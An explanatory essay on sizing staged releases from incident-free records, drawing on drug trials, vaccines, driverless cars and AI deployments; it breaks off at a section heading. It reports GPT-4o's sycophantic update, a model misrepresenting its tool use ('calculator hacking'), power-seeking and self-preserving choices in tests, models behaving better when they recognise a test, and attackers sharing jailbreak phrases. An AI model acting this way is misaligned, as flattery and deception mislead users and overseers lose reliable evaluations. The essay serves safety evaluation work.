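By the rule of three, a developer who sees no incidents in 30,000 exposures can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below 1 in 10,000. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unseen side effect than the true one. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the real rate may be far lower, or zero.

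If the exposure ratio is r, the next stage will bring rn exposures. At a rate of 3/n, these would cause 3r incidents on average. A developer that can tolerate H incidents in that stage can therefore accept an exposure ratio of up to H/3. If it can tolerate 10 incidents, it can accept a ratio of up to about 3.3, so after 30,000 exposures without an incident it can allow 100,000 more.

This applies when the developer wants to limit the number of incidents rather than just their rate. An online shop might accept one failed order in 10,000 however many customers it has, because its revenue grows along with its refunds. After 30,000 orders without a failure, it has the evidence it wanted, and this calculation doesn't limit the size of the next step. For an incident that could injure many people, a developer would presumably want to limit the number.

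### The chance that the next stage is clean too

If the developer wants to avoid even one incident, it needs the probability that the next m exposures will all be clean, given that the last n were. To calculate this by Bayes' rule, it has to say how plausible it found each possible incident rate before the stage began. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

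Under that prior, the chance of n clean exposures is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean exposures is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m are clean once the first n have been:

chance of m more clean exposures = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) ≈ 1/(1 + r)

The chance of no incident in the next stage is 50% at an exposure ratio of 1 and 10% at a ratio of 9. Keeping the chance of any incident under 10% requires a ratio below about 0.11, so 30,000 clean exposures would allow only about 3,300 more. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same result for software in aircraft and other critical systems. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a billion hours without failure can give only even odds that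 it will run for another billion without failing.

The same prior also gives the chance of k or more incidents in the next stage, which is (r/(1 + r))ᵏ. A developer can use this to find the largest step that has a 95% chance of staying within its tolerance:

| Incidents the developer can tolerate | Largest exposure ratio | Further exposures after 30,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
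| 1 | 0.29 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 96,000 |
| 100 | 33 | 1 million |

The figure for 10 incidents is close to the 100,000 that the rule of three allowed. If no incidents are tolerated, the steps are far smaller than those in any of the software schedules described earlier. Even a release that doubles its users at every stage has an exposure ratio of about 1 when all earlier experience counts, so the next stage has only an even chance of passing without an incident.

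The chance of a clean stage depends on its size relative to the clean run before it, not on its absolute size. A clean run of n exposures shows only that the incident rate is probably no more than a few times 1/n, so the next m exposures can bring a few times m/n incidents. A million clean exposures are much better evidence of a low rate than a thousand, but following them with nine million more cancels that advantage. The chance that the nine million are free of incidents is 10%, the same as for 9,000 exposures after a clean 1,000.

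The prior matters too. Littlewood and Strigini give a more general formula, in which

chance of m more clean exposures = ((b + n)/(b + n + m))ᵃ

The number b acts like a number of clean exposures that the developer credits to the system before the stage begins. A smaller a gives more prior weight to rates near zero. The uniform prior sets both to 1. When n is much larger than b, the result for a given a still depends only on the exposure ratio, but changing a can change the result a good deal. At a ratio of 9, the chance of a clean stage is 10% if a is 1, 32% if a is ½, and 1% if a is 2.

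A large b can also raise the chance that further exposures will be clean. Suppose earlier testing was equivalent to 10,000 clean exposures of the same kind. After a clean first stage of 1,000, the chance that 9,000 more will be clean is 11,000/20,000, or 55%, compared with 10% without the testing. Most of that confidence comes from the tests, so the developer needs good reason to think they resembled real use.

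### When the fault may not be there at all

None of these priors gives any weight to a rate of exactly zero. But a program without a particular fault will never fail because of it, and a developer may have some reason to think the fault is absent.

Suppose it puts that chance at only 1%, and keeps the uniform prior for the other 99%. A system without the fault is certain to get through 1,000 exposures. A system with it gets through with a probability of 1/1,001. After 1,000 clean exposures, the chance that the fault is absent is therefore

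0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,001) ≈ 91%

and the chance that the next 9,000 will also be clean is about 92%. Without the 1%, it was 10%.

This is too optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the caution of the uniform prior "deceptive". The prior seems pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, but a system that bad would fail almost immediately, so 1,000 clean exposures look like overwhelming proof that the fault is absent. A fault that causes an incident once in 1,500 exposures is more dangerous here, because about half the time it would cause none in the first 1,000 exposures and then about six in the next 9,000.

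Strigini and Povyakalo therefore ask the developer for a single number, P, the probability that the fault is absent. They make no assumption about how often a faulty system fails. Instead they search for the failure rate q that makes the prediction as bad as possible:

chance of m more clean exposures ≥ lowest value, over all q, of [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. In the example, the worst rate is close to 1 in 1,500, and the guaranteed chance of 9,000 more clean exposures is about 2%. The jump from 10% to 92% therefore came almost entirely from the developer's unsupported assumption about faulty systems.

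Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how strong the prior belief has to be. For a given P, the guarantee again depends only on the exposure ratio:

| Exposure ratio | P needed for a 90% chance of a clean stage | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
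| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

After 1,000 clean exposures, a developer with a P of 1% who wants a 90% chance of a clean next stage can add about 40 more. A clean record helps most when the next stage is small relative to it. If the next stage has as many exposures as the record, a developer with a P of 67% can be 90% confident that the stage will be clean. If it has 100 times as many, the same confidence requires a P of 89%, so the record adds almost nothing.

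### Growing an aircraft or car fleet on its own record

Aircraft regulators face an extreme version of this problem. They require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the life of an aircraft type, which may cover 100 million to a billion flights, but flight tests may provide only about a thousand. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that certification works because nobody needs confidence in all those flights at once. Design checks give some probability that the software is free of dangerous faults. That probability and the flight tests together justify perhaps the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without incident, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

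Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that the software has no such fault, and wants a 95% chance of getting through each stage. The calculation by Bishop and colleagues then supports an exposure ratio of 3. A thousand test flights allow 3,000 more, and the resulting 4,000 allow another 12,000. The total quadruples at each stage and passes 100 million after nine. The chance of ever having a failure stays below 10%, even though nine risks of 5% would add up to 45%, because software without the fault passes every stage. Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory of why certification works, and proposed to test whether it fits the numbers and whether regulators agree with it.

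Bishop and colleagues apply this idea, which they call confidence bootstrapping, to driverless vehicles, and calculate how long a fleet can run before it uses up the exposure its record supports. In one example, five vehicles operate for 24 months in a restricted setting such as a mine, and the operator is 92% sure that they lack dangerous faults. The fleet can then take on five times its past exposure with a 95% chance of no mishap, so the same five vehicles could run for another 120 months. If the operator instead adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up that allowance in about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the allowance lasts more than 15 months.

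Likewise, an AI developer whose evidence supports a ratio of 5 after a four-week stage can admit ten times as many users only if it holds the next review within two weeks.

The numbers are much less favourable for ordinary cars on public roads. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. One published calculation, again based on the rule of three, requires a driverless car to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that knowledge gained before road testing could help a lot. But according to Bishop and colleagues, even 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the target only reduces the requirement to 69 million miles.

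Some safety engineers reject the approach. *SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture on driverless vehicles, argues that bootstrapping from mishap-free testing exposes the public to undue risk, even when it includes a belief that the system is "probably perfect", and that phased releases of updates do the same. It proposes basing confidence on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough, instead of on vehicle testing. The two positions overlap, since Bishop and colleagues also need evidence from outside the trial to obtain P. They disagree about whether anyone can defend a figure such as 80% or 90% well enough to rely on it for other people's safety.

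### Whether a language model can lack a fault

For most harms that worry AI developers, P should be close to zero. Language models sometimes give false medical advice or obey instructions hidden in a web page. Developers already know these faults exist and can only argue about how often they occur. Bishop and colleagues think a real chance of zero failures is plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for the control functions of driverless vehicles, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. It seems even less plausible for a large language model.

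They make an exception for simple safety monitors, such as a device that brakes when an obstacle is too close. AI systems can have similar parts. If a purchasing agent may spend at most $100 at a time, a few lines of ordinary code outside the model can check each payment. Engineers can examine that code closely enough to have good reason to believe it has no faults. That belief covers only the spending limit, so the agent could still buy the wrong thing for $90. Engineers can't justify the same belief about a filter that is itself a machine-learning model.

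A developer might make the weaker claim that the rate is probably below some tiny value, rather than zero. This can work nearly as well when few exposures lie ahead. But if the value is one in a million, the developer can never guarantee more than a 37% chance of getting through a million exposures without an incident, however good the record. For a stage of 10,000 exposures, the limit is 99%. The weaker claim is therefore more useful early in a release, when stages are smaller.

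The developer still needs a source for its probability, and the record of earlier models is an obvious one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method of development has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes would give 86%, enough for an exposure ratio of 10 at 90% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider the underlying assumptions optimistic, because the new product may not resemble the old ones and nobody has a good measure of resemblance. The problem is acute for frontier models, which developers build to do what earlier models could not. If five earlier models had never helped anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, that would have been poor evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, which found software flaws much faster than they did.

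Good engineering practice doesn't resolve the uncertainty either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve the chance of success.

The argument also fails after a single incident, because the incident proves that the fault exists and P falls to zero. The developer can try to remove the fault, but the result is a new system that needs a new prior. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without any clear improvement.

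### Which exposures count

All these formulas assume that past exposures are a fair sample of future ones and that any incident would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a trial reports no harm, researchers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI developer should also ask who the early users were.

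A stage without incidents among vetted partners is weak evidence about how the system will behave with the children, people in distress and criminals who may use it later. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, because people use it differently. Bishop and colleagues note that driving a car in summer is poor evidence about winter, and that a single test vehicle can't visit every region where the fleet will operate. One remedy is to apply the rule of three to each important group separately. If teenagers account for 600 of 30,000 incident-free exposures, the ceiling on the incident rate is 1 in 200 for teenagers, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all users.

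Old evidence can still be useful after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and calculate the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with this and a few other beliefs. In their example, 1,000 incident-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth roughly an eighth of a direct test. Further winter driving adds less and less. The fraction depends on their assumptions, which were favourable. A developer moving from vetted partners to the public usually has reason to expect conditions to get worse, so its old evidence may be worth less than an eighth.

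A stage provides even less evidence when harms take time to appear. If victims take three weeks to discover a fraud, only exposures from the first week of a four-week stage could have led to a discovery by its end. With steady use, the other three-quarters of exposures provide no evidence about that harm. The liver failures from fialuridine began to appear in the thirteenth week of treatment, so a four-week stage would have provided no evidence that the drug was safe from them. Waiting after the stage ends helps, as long as the developer doesn't admit more users in the meantime.

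Then there are incidents that the developer never hears about. If its monitoring catches only a share d of them, a clean record limits the rate of detected incidents to 3/n, and so the true rate only to 3/(dn). A developer can combine these discounts by counting only the exposures that were capable of revealing the harm. The fractions below are only illustrations:

| Discount, applied one after another | Clean exposures that count | Further exposures allowed, tolerating 10 incidents |
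|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Half the exposures came from people like the next users | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| A quarter of those happened long enough ago | 3,750 | 12,500 |
| Monitoring catches one incident in five | 750 | 2,500 |

The largest acceptable exposure ratio has fallen from 3.3 to 0.08, so the next stage should be much smaller than the last. A developer can partly reverse this drop by improving its monitoring, which may be cheaper than running a longer stage. The developer may also learn from near misses, if it can tell how often they turn into harm.

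Poor records can mislead assessors even after an incident is detected. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, even assessors who try to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The filters on an AI model can fail in the same two ways, so a developer should record the dangerous requests that got through separately from the harmless ones that the filter blocked.

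No discount of this kind deals properly with attackers, because they learn. The formulas assume a constant rate, but someone who fails to get round a safeguard will try something else and may publish whatever works. Suppose testers have made 30,000 varied attempts without success. By the rule of three, the next 100,000 attempts of the same kind should produce at most 10 successes. But if one of those successes is a set phrase that 5,000 people copy before the developer blocks it, the developer has 5,000 incidents. It would do better to count each discovery as one incident, then multiply by the number of people likely to use the method before it is blocked. The number of incidents therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer blocks the method as on the size of the step.

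### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes a developer's measurements can't detect the harm. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the company withdrew the update, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

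A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the company ran before the release. The model's results on the standard tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version, and the users with the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release checks included no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user reactions than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

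OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to lessen the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More users in the trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update. The comparison relied on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Many people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can score well on all of these. In the formula above, d was close to zero, so 3/(dn) puts no useful limit on the rate however large n is.

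The ratings were also poor evidence because OpenAI had used the same kind of data to train the model, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings will tend to get more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests did not show how the changes would work together.

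A pause between the small trial and the full release might have limited the damage, but only if OpenAI had looked at something other than ratings. The fault became obvious within about two days of the full release. If OpenAI had held the update at 1% of its weekly users for two days, about 5 million people would have had it. Their written complaints, or a sample of their conversations read by someone looking for problems, could have revealed the fault.

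OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. It also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions point to behaviour problems, even when the figures are good.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. Many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it gained its experience with the early ones when fewer people relied on the model for such advice.

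## Rare failures that a small stage cannot show

A developer can measure the right thing and still miss a harm because it is too rare to occur in a small stage. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in a million uses. In a stage of 10,000 uses, there is a 99% chance that the mistake never happens. In a billion uses, it will happen about 1,000 times.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models, multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. This is a first approximation that leaves out attackers who adapt.

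| Uses | Expected failures at 1 in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

The size of the steps determines how many failures happen before the developer learns of the problem. Suppose the developer reviews the results at the end of each stage, notices every failure, and stops the release after the first stage that has one. If it goes straight from 10,000 uses to a billion, about 1,000 failures will happen before it stops. If each stage has ten times as many uses as the last, the average number of failures is about four, and if each has twice as many, it is between one and two.

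Ordinary staging therefore works well for failures that a developer can tolerate a few times. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs a way to estimate the risk in advance, because staging would reveal the fault only when the catastrophe happened.

### What drug trials can detect

Medicine has long accepted that trials before approval will miss rare side effects. Companies usually test a drug on a few dozen people in phase I, up to a few hundred patients in phase II, and between a few hundred and a few thousand in phase III. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, expects about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 patients has a particular serious side effect during the year, the rule of three shows only that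 its yearly rate is probably below about 3%, as the guideline notes.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) doesn't expect drug companies to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 people has an 86% chance of not appearing in a group of 1,500. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have that side effect.

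The guideline calls for larger or longer trials in some cases, such as when similar drugs have caused a particular serious harm or when a drug offers only a small benefit. AI developers could likewise sensibly run a larger limited stage when an earlier model had a serious but rare failure.

Approval usually sets no limit on how many people may take a drug, so it can be a very large step. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry* notes that a much larger population than in the trials may use a product within a short time, and in different settings. Regulators therefore keep monitoring products after approval. In the US, anyone can report a suspected reaction to a vaccine to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and researchers can investigate suspicious patterns using medical records.

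### RotaShield

In August 1998 the US approved RotaShield, its first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. Earlier trials had hinted at a risk of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into the next. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that in 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 on a placebo. This difference could easily have been chance, but the vaccine's label listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

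About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before approval. Investigators later estimated that it caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so it would have caused about one extra case among those 7,000. Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 children develop the condition in their first year anyway, so the trials had little chance of showing that the vaccine was responsible.

By June 1999 doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that July, describes 15 cases reported to VAERS. These reports were a concern because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose and doctors report only some of the cases they see, although chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in that week. Early data from Minnesota and a Californian healthcare organisation also suggested a higher risk, but both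 had too few cases for statistical significance.

On 16 July CDC recommended postponing vaccination while it investigated. It expected better data within months, and in most areas the next rotavirus season was four to six months away, so a pause would do little harm. Later studies confirmed the link. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* summarises one in which vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. By the end of the year, VAERS had received 112 reports.

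Each infant was due to receive three doses, so 1.5 million doses went to at least 500,000 infants, more than 70 times the number who had received RotaShield in trials. At one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, the vaccine would have caused at least 50 to 100 cases.

An intermediate stage could have revealed the harm sooner. If 100,000 infants had received all three doses, chance alone would have produced about three cases within a week of a dose, and the vaccine would have added 10 to 20, most of them in that same week. Following up every infant would have made the difference clear. Relying on voluntary reports would have been riskier, since CDC estimates that VAERS missed about half of the cases.

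### The trials that followed

When the RotaShield problem emerged, the drug company Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the much larger trial that Merck then ran. Companies usually test a new vaccine on about 5,000 to 10,000 people before approval. Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo, and to add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000 in total, if the results weren't clear enough. If the vaccine was harmless, 60,000 infants would have only about eight cases in the 42 days after any dose.

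An independent board reviewed each confirmed case as it arose and could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccinated group had significantly more cases. In simulations, this rule stopped the trial of a harmless vaccine 6% of the time and the trial of a vaccine as risky as RotaShield between 85% and 91% of the time.

Merck had to add one group of 10,000 infants, and the trial took four years. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants, and five among 34,003 who received the placebo. These results made a risk as large as RotaShield's unlikely but did not rule out a smaller one.

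A smaller risk appeared once RotaTeq was in wide use. In *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013) studied almost 1.3 million doses and estimated 1.1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's risk. By the rule of thumb for canary releases, a trial would have needed roughly a million infants in each group to detect this, even if it looked only at the week after the first dose. According to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, health authorities didn't change their overall recommendations, because the benefits still exceeded the risk.

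The oral polio vaccine causes paralysis about once in every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses. Even Merck's trial would probably have missed a harm that rare.

### Rare situations on the road

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026. Fortune reported in November that, by the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California nevertheless barred them from freeways that month, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026.

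The crash record and the freeway incidents are compatible, because a mile on a quiet street tests whether the car can avoid an ordinary collision but not whether it can handle a police roadblock. The relevant experience for that is the number of roadblocks the cars have met, which may be very small even after millions of miles. Waymo withdrew only the permission that the incidents had called into question and kept its cars running on city streets.

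### Forecasting failures from near misses

An AI developer can run tests far more cheaply than a vaccine company, but popular models answer billions of queries a day, so even a million test prompts are a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

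A language model can answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that its answer to a particular query shows the behaviour in question, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A query with a p of 1% will usually look harmless if a tester tries it once. The researchers convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

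The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that differences between them are visible. In many cases, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises:

log(share of queries above the score) ≈ a × score + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it. For the worst of n future queries, they look for the score that only one query in n exceeds:

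forecast score = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast score rises with n. To turn it back into a probability, they calculate p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, and the forecast is as follows:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
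|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 million | 0 | 37% |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would probably have seen no harmful answer. But the scores show that a million such queries would probably include at least one that draws a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer to a request. They used small samples of the requests to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger sample was to produce a harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within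 a factor of ten of the true value.

The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. Across all settings for the worst query, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) with the new method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) with the bell curve. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is. The new method's average error is still large, and since 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off.

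The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each query is tried once. This chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces a harmful answer, because many small chances add up. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

Another experiment tested forecasts of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts that used the bell curve. The questions were multiple choice, however, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

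### How far to trust the extrapolation

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated deployment queries from the same source, assumed that users don't adapt to the model's answers, and tested the method over at most three powers of ten. In a real release, new kinds of users can bring different queries, and attackers can learn from their failures. Real releases also often exceed the tested range. The forecast uses only ten queries, so it can change a good deal with the choice of test set.

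Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had written, taken from a public collection of chats. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

The paper shows mathematically how the forecast can be too low. If a rare type of prompt is missing from the test but present in deployment, the line fitted to the test's highest scores describes only the common types. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that defeats the safeguards. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a million prompts in deployment would contain about 100. The forecast can also be too low if the highest scores climb faster than a straight line.

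Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, while discouraging changes that would make the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety. A developer that tries this should check the result with tests it didn't use in training.

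The expansion ratio is the number of deployment queries divided by the number of test queries. The evidence from Jones and colleagues makes a forecast-based ratio of 100 defensible if users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did and the forecast risk is at most a tenth of what the developer would accept. A million test queries would then support 100 million deployment queries. Without such a forecast, a clean record supports a ratio of only about 3, even if the developer can tolerate ten incidents.

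The results on real prompts justify more caution. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's examples, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low at a ratio of only 8, so a tenfold margin would not have been enough. Before relying on a ratio of 100, a developer should check whether forecasts from its earlier stages matched what happened in the stages that followed. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would also allow it to include new kinds of queries as users send them.

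### Predictions checked against real use

OpenAI has compared its predictions about new models with what the models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

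For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They finalised the predictions before looking at the results, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

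Much of this accuracy came from the similarity between successive models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

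The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over 100 million conversations, that would mean 35,200 cases instead of the predicted 1,700. Most of the largest errors seem to have occurred because the simulated setting didn't match the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

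This method gives the model little reason to suspect a test, which matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

A simulation of this kind can partly replace a first stage without exposing any users, but it is likely to miss failures that are too rare for its sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and the chance of missing it is about 90%. Old conversations also can't show how a model will handle a new ability, such as making payments, because the earlier model never had it.

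### Producing rare failures on purpose

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample situations in which failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves in 10% of its answers, and each bad answer is 10,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The original's failure rate is then 10% divided by 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The researchers can estimate this rate from a few hundred answers, whereas ordinary testing would need several hundred thousand.

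The difficulty is getting the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. If it produces only one type of bad answer, the researchers will miss the other types and underestimate the risk. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods of producing representative failures from a small language model. They generated a billion answers to 20 prompts, which gave them genuine examples of behaviours that occur at rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. They then measured how closely each method's examples matched the genuine ones and how many model runs the method needed.

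No method was accurate with only a few runs. Giving the model special instructions took few runs, but the resulting failures were a poor match for the real ones. Training it on genuine failures gave a better match with enough runs, but took about a million to catch up with the less demanding methods. The researchers also had to find those genuine failures first, which took an average of 100,000 runs each for the rarest behaviours. For a one-in-a-million failure, a developer would need about a million runs to find one example.

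## Harms that depend on how many people or agents use a system at once

The rare mistake in the previous section happened once in a million uses, however many people had the system. Other harms become more or less common per use as adoption grows. A court clerk can deal with one claim written with AI the morning it arrives, but if everyone in the city sends one, claims may wait for months, even though each is no worse than the first. A developer can't predict such a harm by measuring its rate in a small stage and multiplying by the number of users. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on how many others have the system.

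The arithmetic is simplest when a harm requires two users to meet. For example, AI agents that negotiate prices for their owners might have a fault that occurs only when both sides use one. If a share s of people have an agent and people deal with each other at random, both sides have an agent in a share s² of deals. That is one deal in 10,000 at 1% adoption and one in 100 at 10%. A tenfold increase in adoption therefore exposes 100 times as many deals to the fault. In Google's terms, this fault is of order two, and one that needs three agents is of order three.

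### How adoption changes the harm

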